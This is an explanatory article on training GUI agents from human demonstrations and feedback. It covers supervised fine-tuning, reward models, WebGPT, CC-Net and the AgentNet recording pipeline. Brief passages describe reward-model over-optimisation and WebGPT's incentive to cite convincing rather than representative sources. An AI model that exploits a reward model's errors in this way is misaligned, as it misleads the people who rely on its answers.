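# Training GUI agents from human demonstrations and human feedback

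## GUI agents and the two-stage training of language models

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI model that operates a computer or phone through its graphical user interface, meaning the windows, buttons, menus and text fields on the screen. It reads the screen and issues clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Older automation tools were brittle. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to scripts of the 1990s that replayed recorded screen coordinates and failed as soon as someone moved a button or renamed a field. A GUI agent looks at the screen again before every action, so in principle it can use any program a person can, including old business software with no programming interface.

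GUI agents have improved quickly. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, ran on a model that completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks checked by scripts. Humans completed 72.4%, according to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the benchmark, according to the official table that Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces. The two models' scores are only roughly comparable because of the repairs, but the repairs can hardly explain a gap that large. Developers have since turned to longer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 72.6% (with partial credit) on OSWorld 2.0, where the model needs about 40 minutes per task.

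Developers train many of these agents with a two-stage method borrowed from chat models. The model first learns to imitate examples that people recorded, then improves using judgements of its own attempts. This method made chat models useful, but how much of it carries over to agents depends on what an agent does at each step and on what the training formulas assume.

### The agent's loop

In one trial task, OpenAI had its Operator model create a project called "Weekend Grocery Shopping" in Todoist, a to-do list application, and add seven products to it. The model succeeded in all ten attempts.

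A run could go like this (the coordinates are invented). The software around the model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the instruction. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and then one action, such as click(212, 388), which clicks the plus sign beside the list of projects. The software carries out the click, waits for the page to react and takes a new screenshot, which shows an empty box for the project's name. The model responds with write("Weekend Grocery Shopping"). The cycle continues through all seven products until the model issues terminate("success"). OpenAI describes this cycle as perception, reasoning and action.

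One observation together with the action taken on it is a *step*. The full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt is a *trajectory*, whether a person or a model made the attempt. If $I$ is the instruction, $o_t$ the screenshot at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action, a trajectory is

$$\tau = (I, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T).$$

A *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person recorded while completing a stated task. The shopping list task takes perhaps twenty steps, close to the average of 18.6 in AgentNet, a collection of 22,625 human demonstrations. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released AgentNet along with an open family of agents.

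The *action space* is the fixed list of actions an agent may issue. Wang and colleagues use twelve: single, double, triple and middle clicks, moving and dragging the mouse, scrolling, typing text, pressing a key, pressing a combination of keys, waiting, and terminating with success or failure. No keyboard or mouse input corresponds to terminating, so the developers append that action to each human recording.

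Even with only twelve kinds of action, an agent has many choices, because a click needs a position and an ordinary 1920-by-1080 screen has about two million pixels. Finding the position that an instruction or intention refers to is called *grounding*. It is a separate skill from planning, because an agent may correctly decide to press "Add task" and then click the wrong icon. Models have become much better at grounding. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill, Wang and colleagues' largest model scored 60.8% in 2025, and OpenAI reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

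The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The whole history appears in the condition because a screenshot is only part of the truth about a computer. It does not show the contents of the clipboard, the files in closed folders, or whether a website's server has stored the last entry. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts on a hidden state and sees only evidence of it. In practice developers shorten the history. Images take up a lot of the model's input, so Wang and colleagues supply three screenshots by default and describe earlier actions in brief text.

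The computer has a part in every trajectory too. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula for the simpler case in which the agent sees the full state $s_t$:

$$P(\tau) = P(s_0)\;\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\;P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\;\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\;P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\cdots$$

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of the starting state, times the probability of each action the policy chose, times the probability of each response from the computer. Training can change only the action probabilities, because the software determines the computer's responses, including slow pages and unexpected pop-ups.

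Some of those responses are hard to undo. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the agent, describes a test of the model on 100 realistic prompts without safeguards. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five were more serious, because the user could not fully reverse them or because they might have done real harm. In one case the model emailed the wrong person, and in another it set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

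### How a chat model learns to answer

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The pretrained model contains a lot of information but answers questions poorly. Lambert notes that if it is given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are common on the web.

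Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this with examples. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training makes those answers more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The model predicts each token of the answer from the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the human writer wrote next, summed over the answer. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given 0.01 adds 4.6, so training is influenced most by the tokens the model considered unlikely. The sum leaves out the prompt's tokens because the model only needs to learn to answer questions, not to predict them.

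In the formula, $y$ can be any sequence of tokens, including an action such as "click(212, 388)", and $x$ can be a screenshot and an instruction. This is why the method transfers so easily from chat to GUIs. Fine-tuning on demonstrations in this way is *behaviour cloning*, an older term from robotics and control.

Imitation is limited for both kinds of model because the loss rewards agreement with one particular answer, token by token, and carries no information about which other answers would have been just as good or much worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that information. Its best-known form comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, a direct forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations for a fine-tuning set of some 13,000 prompts.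 For another set of 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

To turn comparisons into a score, the developers train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r(x, y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

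$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$. It depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

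The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their contractors agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted choices with 72.4% accuracy for labellers in the training data and 69.6% for other labellers. The reward models are therefore nearly as accurate as the labels allow, but they only approximate the preferences of a few dozen people.

In the last step the model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

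$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the answers that the current policy produces. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. An answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model contributes a log ratio of 2.3, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy would tend towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this step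 and needed no new human labels, because the reward model scored the answers instead of the labellers.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3. Both stages contributed, since fine-tuning on demonstrations worked better than careful prompting, and adding the feedback stage improved the results further.

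Ouyang and colleagues call their environment a *bandit* environment, after the one-armed bandit. It presents a prompt, takes one response, returns a reward and ends. In Lambert's comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning, the trajectory formula for this set-up typically omits the environment's factors, such as $P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)$, because a model's answer does not determine the next prompt.

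Chat models are now trained in more than these two stages. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024 that Lambert helped to build, was fine-tuned on about a million examples and trained on about a million preference pairs. After that, it was trained with reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, meaning scores from a program or reference answer instead of a person's judgement. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into one. The phrase "demonstrations, then human feedback" is therefore a better description of the core method than of any current product.

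### From answers to trajectories

The parts of the recipe have fairly natural counterparts on a computer screen.

| Role in training | Chat model | GUI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Broad data for pretraining | Text from the web | Screen recordings |
| Example to imitate | Written answer | Demonstration |
| Human preference | Two compared answers | Two compared trajectories |
| Learned source of reward | Reward model | Trajectory judge |

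The method in the preference row has the longest history. Researchers first developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, where people compared clips of an agent's behaviour. Researchers later applied it to language models, and among the early examples was WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser. Comparing a GUI agent's trajectories is similar to the method's original use, although a trajectory of twenty screenshots takes longer to judge than a few seconds of a video game.

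The pretraining row is the weakest. Most GUI agents start from a *vision-language model*, which has already learned from text and images, and are trained on recorded actions only during fine-tuning. Standard Intelligence, which trains its own agent on screen video, argues in *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* that a general computer agent needs an internet-scale video corpus, just as GPT-3 needed one of text. It puts the largest open dataset of computer actions at under 20 hours of video at 30 frames per second. That figure seems low given AgentNet's 22,625 recorded tasks, but it probably counts only stored frames. AgentNet's roughly 420,000 steps, at one screenshot each, would fill about four hours at that rate, though the people who recorded them worked for far longer. By either measure, the dataset is far smaller than the supply of web text.

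The correspondence may fail in three places:

- An agent's actions change what it sees next, so one wrong click can lead to screens that no demonstration covers, and errors can compound.
- Little recorded action data exists to pretrain on.
- A program can often check whether a computer task succeeded, which makes a human judge less necessary than in conversation.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Operator

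Operator is a leading product whose training can be compared with the chat recipe, because OpenAI published a short account of it. According to the system card, OpenAI started from GPT-4o, its general model of the time, and combined supervised learning on specialised data with reinforcement learning. Supervised learning taught the model the perception and input control needed to read the screen and click accurately on its elements. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events, which OpenAI calls higher-level capabilities. The data included public machine learning datasets, web crawls, and demonstrations by human trainers of how to solve tasks on a computer.

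The two stages follow the same order as in chat model training, and each plausibly teaches something different. Recordings of people doing a task flawlessly show a model where to click but much less about what to do after a mistake, which it can learn by making mistakes and finding out which recoveries succeed. Familiarity with an interface also mattered. The model succeeded in only four out of ten attempts on an online HTML editor, and OpenAI linked the failures partly to interfaces that the model had rarely encountered in training.

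OpenAI does not give the number of demonstrations, the hours of human work or, most importantly here, the source of the rewards. Its training description says that human trainers demonstrated tasks, but not that they compared or rated the model's attempts, or that the rewards came from human preferences. Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe the system as combining "RLHF-style alignment" with reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable outcomes. Both parts of that description are reasonable guesses, but OpenAI confirms neither in its two documents.

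Other industry descriptions offer weak evidence against the use of human preferences. Standard Intelligence's summary of the usual recipe for a computer-use agent describes the second stage as building reinforcement learning environments for particular tasks, and doesn't mention people comparing trajectories. The host of a Sequoia Capital podcast, introducing the team behind Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, said the agent learned to use tools through reinforcement learning across thousands of virtual machines. That much practice would be hard to score by hand, but a reward model trained on human judgements could score it, as one did for InstructGPT.

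## Early systems trained on demonstrations and feedback

OpenAI did not specify where Operator's rewards came from, but researchers described two earlier agents in enough detail to compare the possible sources. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) learned from people's comparisons of its answers, while DeepMind's CC-Net (2022) learned from scores computed by the tasks' own code. Both also learned from human demonstrations. A 2017 project had earlier tried much the same approach with very little data.

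### World of Bits and MiniWoB++

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) aimed to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real websites, and the researchers cached the web traffic so that agents could practise on an offline copy. The project also produced MiniWoB, a collection of 160-by-210-pixel web pages, each with one small task, such as pressing a named button or filling in a form. A program scores each attempt when it ends, usually +1 for success and −1 for failure.

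The agents first imitated the demonstrations and then practised with reinforcement learning. The researchers had about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, 17 hours in all, which was not enough. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022), the paper on CC-Net, reports that agents that only imitated solved just 5% more tasks than an agent acting at random. Reinforcement learning was also difficult because an agent clicking around a flight-booking form almost never books the right flight by accident, and if it never earns a reward, it has nothing to learn from.

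Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, added harder tasks to the collection and called the result MiniWoB++. They also examined the failures of agents that cloned ten demonstrations per task and then practised. Some pressed "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, probably because every demonstration contained that click while the boxes differed between demonstrations. Others repeatedly ticked and unticked the same box.

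They used the demonstrations to guide exploration rather than imitating them directly. From a recording of someone forwarding an email, their program derived outlines such as "click an email title, click a Forward button, type an address, click Send". The agent then explored only actions that fitted an outline, and a neural network learned from the successful attempts. With the same few demonstrations, this method beat behavioral cloning followed by reinforcement learning by an average of 42 percentage points on their tasks. On a page with five to twelve boxes to tick, the success rate rose from 0% to 84%. However, the method depended on limiting the agent to clicking page elements and typing text copied from the instruction, which ruled out half of the 80 public MiniWoB tasks.

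### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) started from a much stronger model, GPT-3, and trained it to answer questions using a web browser, first with demonstrations and then with human comparisons. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The model used a text-based browser. At each step it received a summary with the question, the visible part of the current page and its past actions, and replied with one command. It could search with Bing, follow a numbered link, scroll, find text in the page, go back, or quote a passage. It had no memory of earlier steps beyond what the summary contained. When it finished browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. For a question about why people consider certain words "bad", it gathered five quotations from the websites of Vermont Public Radio,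 the University of Virginia and the language company Babbel, and wrote a paragraph citing two of them, both from Vermont Public Radio.

Before this training, GPT-3 could already read and summarise, but it had not learned the format of the browser commands. Nakano and colleagues therefore collected 6,209 demonstrations. The demonstrators used a graphical version of the browser with essentially the same information and actions, and the software recorded their choices as commands for the model to imitate.

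The researchers also collected 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers to the same question. Each comparison was slow because the labeller had to take each answer in turn, rating the trustworthiness of its sources and marking which claims the quotations supported, before giving an overall verdict. Training used only the verdict, reduced to better, worse or equal. Two labellers agreed 73% of the time, about the same rate as InstructGPT's contractors. The five most active of the 56 contractors supplied about half the data.

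From this material Nakano and colleagues built the system in four parts:

- **Behaviour cloning.** They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrators' commands and answers.
- **Reward model.** They trained a copy of the cloned model to predict which answer labellers would prefer, using about 16,000 comparisons and keeping the rest for evaluation.
- **Reinforcement learning.** They improved the cloned model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward was the reward model's score at the end of an episode, with a penalty for drifting from the cloned model.
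- **Best-of-n sampling.** They let a model answer the same question $n$ times and kept the answer with the highest score.

The last method, which they also call rejection sampling, changes nothing in the model. For a question $x$ and sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \; r(x, y_i),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. Each $y_i$ comes from a separate browsing session with its own searches and quotations.

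The best system used the largest GPT-3 model, trained to imitate the demonstrations, and picked the best of 64 answers. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as evidence that the feedback was essential, because they would not expect a model that only imitates people to beat them more than half the time. They note that such a model could still do so by making fewer careless slips. Other evaluators, working from simpler instructions, preferred the system's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

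Neither figure measures truth directly, because labellers checked only whether the quotations supported the claims and did not research the facts. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for picking convincing sources over representative ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, 75% of the system's answers were true, a higher share than GPT-3's but lower than people's. When asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, the system wrongly replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true.

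### Why picking the best of 64 beat reinforcement learning

Best-of-64 sampling helped much more than reinforcement learning, although both used the same reward model. Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers from the behaviour-cloned model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the reinforcement learning model to a single behaviour-cloned answer 58% of the time. These rates correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the Bradley–Terry scale.

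Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The simplest is that 64 attempts use far more computation when answering. The web is also unpredictable, and a system that makes many attempts can visit more sites and decide afterwards which visits were useful. A model with one attempt must choose links before knowing what they contain.

Another reason is that the reward model had learned mostly from answers by cloned models and best-of-n systems. Reinforcement learning changes the policy and may lead it to kinds of answer that the reward model has rarely seen and scores too highly, whereas best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers the cloned model already gives. In a follow-up, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this over-optimisation and found that it follows a different mathematical form under each method. Finally, reinforcement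 learning has many more settings to tune than best-of-n sampling, which has almost none.

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling gave little benefit beyond best-of-n alone. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, so best-of-n has less variety to choose from. Reinforcement learning also lost much of its original advantage over cloning when Nakano and colleagues tuned the cloned model more carefully.

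More demonstrations would have been a poor substitute for feedback. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's score by about 0.13 points. If that trend had continued, matching the 0.75-point gain from best-of-64 sampling would have taken more than 50 times as many demonstrations, and the gains would probably have shrunk well before then.

WebGPT could make 64 attempts at a question without side effects because it could only search and follow links. An agent that sends emails or buys tickets can make repeated attempts only where someone can reset the computer between them. In ordinary use it gets one attempt, so improving the policy itself is more valuable than it appears from WebGPT's results.

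### CC-Net

Humphreys and colleagues returned to the World of Bits combination of imitation and reinforcement learning and kept the method simple. They suspected that it had failed in 2017 mainly for lack of data. They paid 77 people to complete the 104 tasks of MiniWoB++ and recorded more than 2.4 million demonstrations. These took about 6,300 hours, nearly 400 times the 17 hours in World of Bits.

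CC-Net used a mouse and keyboard as the human demonstrators did. It could move the pointer, click, press and release the button, turn the wheel, and press keys. Unlike a person, it also had the Document Object Model (DOM), which is the browser's internal list of a page's elements and their text, and a list of the text strings a task might require. It read the DOM alongside the pixels and used the list of strings to enter a whole name or date in one action. The network started from random weights, without a pretrained language model, and had a basic vocabulary of 370 words.

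The researchers removed failed demonstrations, about 5% of the total. The task code had already scored every attempt, so they only had to drop those with a final reward below 0.5. They also cut most of the moments in which people did nothing.

They then trained a single network on all the tasks, adding two losses with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{V-MPO}}(\theta).$$

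The first term is the behaviour cloning loss. The second is the loss from V-MPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more probable when they led to higher reward in the agent's own attempts. Both losses applied from the first update, so CC-Net learned from demonstrations and its own attempts at the same time, whereas a chat model learns from demonstrations first. Humphreys and colleagues mention early signs that starting with behaviour cloning alone would have been more efficient.

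CC-Net matched the average human score across the 104 tasks. Training with either loss alone scored much lower, and some individual tasks show why. The scores for reinforcement learning alone come from Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, a later comparison of agents on this benchmark, and the other scores come from Humphreys and colleagues. A perfect score is 1.

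| Task | People | Cloning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisect an angle | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Choose a date | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Tick many checkboxes | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

An agent can learn to bisect an angle by trial and error, because a lucky click earns the reward. The flight form is harder because it has more than 1.9 billion possible variations and requires several correct entries in a row. Without demonstrations, the agent presumably never reached a reward, and with demonstrations alone it came close to success but didn't achieve it. Imitation brought the agent close enough to start earning rewards, and practice then removed the remaining errors. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per condition, so small differences between scores mean little, but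 a jump from 0.00 to 0.87 is hard to attribute to chance.

CC-Net failed completely at two tasks. In "simon-says", the page shows a random sequence of buttons and the player has to repeat it. CC-Net sampled the screen only about twice a second and often missed a button. People also found it hard, scoring 0.62. In "terminal", the player has to find and delete a file by typing Unix commands. People scored 0.88 after some training. Humphreys and colleagues could not explain CC-Net's failure, since it handled other tasks that required typing one key at a time.

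CC-Net acted through a mouse and keyboard, but it relied heavily on the DOM as well as the screen image. Its performance fell by 75% when the researchers withheld the DOM. Withholding the list of text strings lowered performance less, because the agent had learned from the human recordings to highlight words in the instruction and drag them into the form.

### How far the data explains the result

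Humphreys and colleagues suspected that the amount of data mattered, so they retrained CC-Net on smaller portions of the demonstrations. Training on a thousandth of the collection, about six hours, gave no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone. The network quickly memorised those few examples and predicted people's actions poorly on new ones. Performance kept improving as they added demonstrations, up to the full collection.

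This is consistent with the disappointing results of 2017, but it does not show that 6,300 hours are necessary. The researchers reduced the weight of the cloning loss for smaller datasets to slow memorisation, and they acknowledge that other adjustments might have made better use of limited data. Liu and colleagues had already done well on some tasks with ten demonstrations or fewer.

*From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reused CC-Net's demonstrations for 59 of the tasks to train Pix2Act, an agent whose only input was pixels. Its network had first learned to reconstruct simplified page code from screenshots of web pages. Cloning alone scored 66.5 out of 100 with this pretraining and 17.1 without it. CC-Net had probably needed many of its demonstrations just to learn how to read a screen.

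The tasks were also very short. The 2.4 million demonstrations took 6,300 hours, averaging about nine seconds each, and Shaw and colleagues count roughly three steps per demonstration, compared with 18.6 in AgentNet. CC-Net averaged about 23,000 demonstrations per task. Recording that many for one 15-minute task would take nearly 5,800 hours, almost as long as the whole CC-Net collection. That many might not be necessary, because a pretrained model already has some knowledge and CC-Net learned each task faster when it trained on all of them together. But longer tasks have more chances for error and more varied screens. Experiments with nine-second tasks cannot show which effect is larger.

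### Rewards from people and rewards from code

WebGPT and CC-Net used similar amounts of human time but divided it differently. A WebGPT demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrations and 3,600 hours of comparisons. All of CC-Net's 6,300 hours went into demonstrations. A program scored CC-Net's practice attempts, so it could score any number of them without using human time and without the disagreements that limited WebGPT's labels.

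A program can score MiniWoB++ tasks because they have exact answers. It can check whether a flight booking matches the instruction, but no short program can decide which of two explanations of swearing is more useful. Humphreys and colleagues note that the benchmark tests whether an agent can turn a clear instruction into clicks, but not whether it can work out what a person wants, which is harder.

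Demonstrations were still necessary with either source of reward. WebGPT needed them to learn its commands before its answers were worth comparing, and CC-Net needed them to get any reward on the harder tasks.

### What replaced them

Pretrained models have replaced CC-Net's approach of training a network from scratch. Shaw and colleagues' Pix2Act, which did not see the DOM, outperformed human crowdworkers on its 59 tasks after further training with rewards from the task code. Kim and colleagues did no training on the tasks. They put two or three demonstrations per task into the prompt of a GPT model, which read the page's code, and had the model criticise and revise its own plans. The full CC-Net still scored higher than this agent, but CC-Net without its list of ready-made text strings scored 6% lower than the agent. Kim and colleagues also found that the original GPT-3 did badly, while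 versions fine-tuned to follow instructions did much better. Their agent used few demonstrations of computer tasks, but it relied on a great deal of human data from the model's earlier chat training.

WebGPT used a text browser. Later agents such as Operator work from the screen and can fill in forms as well as follow links. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy calls his own early work at OpenAI on agents that operated web pages "way too early". He says that rewards were too rare for an agent that began by pressing keys at random, and that today's developers succeed because they build computer-using agents on top of large language models.

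## Recording demonstrations and turning them into training data

Unlike the MiniWoB++ pages, ordinary software does not score people's attempts. A recording of someone editing a spreadsheet consists of a video and a long list of mouse and keyboard signals. Developers have to work out from these what the person did, what the screen showed at the time and whether the task succeeded. Wang and colleagues describe this work in detail for AgentNet, from choosing the applications to producing the training examples.

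### Choosing tasks and people

Wang and colleagues surveyed popular software and listed about 200 applications and websites, including Photoshop, Slack and Amazon. Demonstrators chose from the list instead of being assigned tasks, because people know different programs, especially professional ones. They could also watch YouTube tutorials for ideas. The researchers asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five. Tasks averaged 18.6 steps, compared with 7.3 in Mind2Web, an earlier collection of web tasks. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the tasks, and it labeled 31% as involving more than one application or website and 13% as requiring professional knowledge.

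Other developers plan more of the work in advance. For the phone agent in *AppCopilot*, Fan, Dang and colleagues (2025) had specialists write instruction templates for the main functions of more than 30 popular Chinese apps. Users and annotators then filled in the blanks from their own experience, which produced about 50,000 instructions. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes mapping each application's functions and ranking tasks by how often people do them, how much people benefit and how well the skill transfers elsewhere. Planning gives more even coverage, but people who choose their own tasks are more likely to know how to do them. They probably favour familiar software, though, and nearly half of AgentNet involves web applications.

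The 634 people who recorded demonstrations for AgentNet were students, employees of four annotation companies, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Prolific. They supplied 24,095 tasks before final checks. Prolific workers were nearly half of the people but supplied only 5% of the tasks, about four each. The companies' 167 employees supplied more than half of the tasks. The dataset therefore mostly reflects the habits of far fewer than 634 people.

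The 22,625 released tasks include about 12,000 on Windows, 5,000 on macOS and 5,000 on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The Chinese AI company Moonshot recorded the Ubuntu tasks and released only some of them. Wang and colleagues trained two of their models on 41,428 tasks, nearly twice the public number, so outsiders cannot fully repeat that training.

### From raw signals to actions

The AgentNet recorder runs in the background on the demonstrator's own computer. It captures video of the screen, all mouse and keyboard input, and the *accessibility tree*, a list of on-screen elements that the operating system provides for screen readers and similar tools. A browser plug-in also saves the code of web pages.

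A typical task produces thousands of signals. Moving the mouse generates a stream of position reports, and each key generates one signal when it goes down and another when it comes up. An agent needs only the dozen or so kinds of action in its action space. Wang and colleagues' software therefore merges the signals by fixed rules, a process they call *action reduction*:

- Mouse movement before a click or drag counts as preparation, and the software keeps only its start and end positions.
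- Successive scroll signals in one direction become a single scroll with their total distance.
- Successive key presses become one string of text.
- A modifier key pressed with another key, such as Ctrl with C, becomes one hotkey action.
- Gestures with several parts, such as drags and double clicks, become single actions.

The last rule needs some care because the log can contain stray single clicks before a double click. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026), which describes another agent that learns from recordings, uses similar rules and deletes these clicks. Otherwise, an agent might learn to click an icon once before double-clicking it.

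Fan and colleagues avoid most of this reconstruction by asking people to declare each action before they perform it. The annotator chooses "click", "swipe" or "type" from a menu floating over the phone's screen, and the tool then records the position, the path of the finger or the text. Each entry is already in the agent's format, so the software does not have to infer whether a touch was a click or the beginning of a swipe. However, the annotator has to stop at every step, so the task loses its natural pace. The method seems better suited to phones, which have few gestures, than to desktop programs. Fan and colleagues justify it by the consistency of the records, not by a comparison with background recording.

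### Choosing the screenshot

Developers must then pair each action with a picture of the screen, a step Wang and colleagues call *state-action matching*. If they use the video frame at the moment of the click, the pointer will already be on the button, and the button may have changed colour. A model trained on such frames could learn to click wherever the pointer is. It would predict the recorded clicks almost perfectly without understanding the instruction, but in real use it would click wherever the last action left the pointer.

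Clicks make up 57% to 64% of AgentNet's actions, depending on the operating system, so this mistake would spoil most of the dataset. For each click, Wang and colleagues' software goes back to when the mouse began to move towards the target, then searches backwards for the last visually distinct frame. That frame shows roughly what the person saw when deciding where to click.

Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Suite*, used a simpler rule when they prepared recordings to test models. If one action happened at time $\tau_{t-1}$ and the next at $\tau_t$, the screenshot for the second action comes from halfway between them:

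$$\frac{\tau_{t-1} + \tau_t}{2}.$$

A screenshot from the halfway point usually shows the pointer before it reaches its target, but it may be taken before the page has finished loading. Nayak and colleagues also found that their logs often recorded a pointer movement and then a click on the same spot as separate actions. They removed the movement and paired the click with the movement's earlier screenshot.

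Which video frame to pair with an action depends on how the frame will be used. *Work2Skill* (2026), which turns recordings into reusable skills for agents, stores the time gap between each action and its image. In one example, a person clicks a Calendar button 3.908 seconds into the video, and the image comes from exactly the same moment. That image is good evidence of what the person clicked, but in imitation training it would reveal the action the model is supposed to predict.

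### A short task from start to finish

In this invented example, a demonstrator records the task "Create a note that says 'milk' and save it" on a 1920-by-1080 screen. The recorder logs 52 signals in five and a half seconds. The software then merges them into three actions and adds a fourth to mark the end.

| Time (milliseconds) | Raw signals | Merged action |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200–1,650 | 38 mouse movements | None (preparation for the click) |
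| 1,800–1,880 | Left button down and up at (192, 54) | click(192, 54) |
| 2,600–3,480 | M, I, L and K, each down and up | write("milk") |
| 4,000–4,260 | Ctrl down, S down, S up, Ctrl up | hotkey(ctrl, s) |
| 5,500 | Recording ends | terminate("success") |

The software then chooses a screenshot for each action and produces four training rows.

| Screenshot | What it shows | Earlier actions | Output to learn |
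|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1,200 | List of notes, with the pointer far from the button | None | Click the "New note" button: click(x=0.100, y=0.050) |
| Just before 2,600 | An empty note | Clicked "New note" | Type "milk": write("milk") |
| Just before 4,000 | A note that says "milk" | Clicked "New note", typed "milk" | Save the note: hotkey(ctrl, s) |
| 5,500 | The saved note | All three actions | Finish: terminate("success") |

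Every row also contains the task instruction and a description of the available actions, and later rows can include earlier screenshots. In Wang and colleagues' format, only the output in the last column counts towards the training loss. The click position is a fraction of the screen's width and height (192/1920 and 54/1080), so the same format works for all of AgentNet's screens, from 720p to 4K. After the recording, a language model writes the sentence that describes each action, along with longer reasoning.

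The halfway rule would put the wrong screenshot in the third row of this example. If the software stamps the typing with the time of its first key, 2,600, the screenshot for saving comes from 3,300. At that moment the note contains only "mil", because the demonstrator does not press K until about 3,400. The model would be trained on an example of someone saving an unfinished note.

### Checking the recordings

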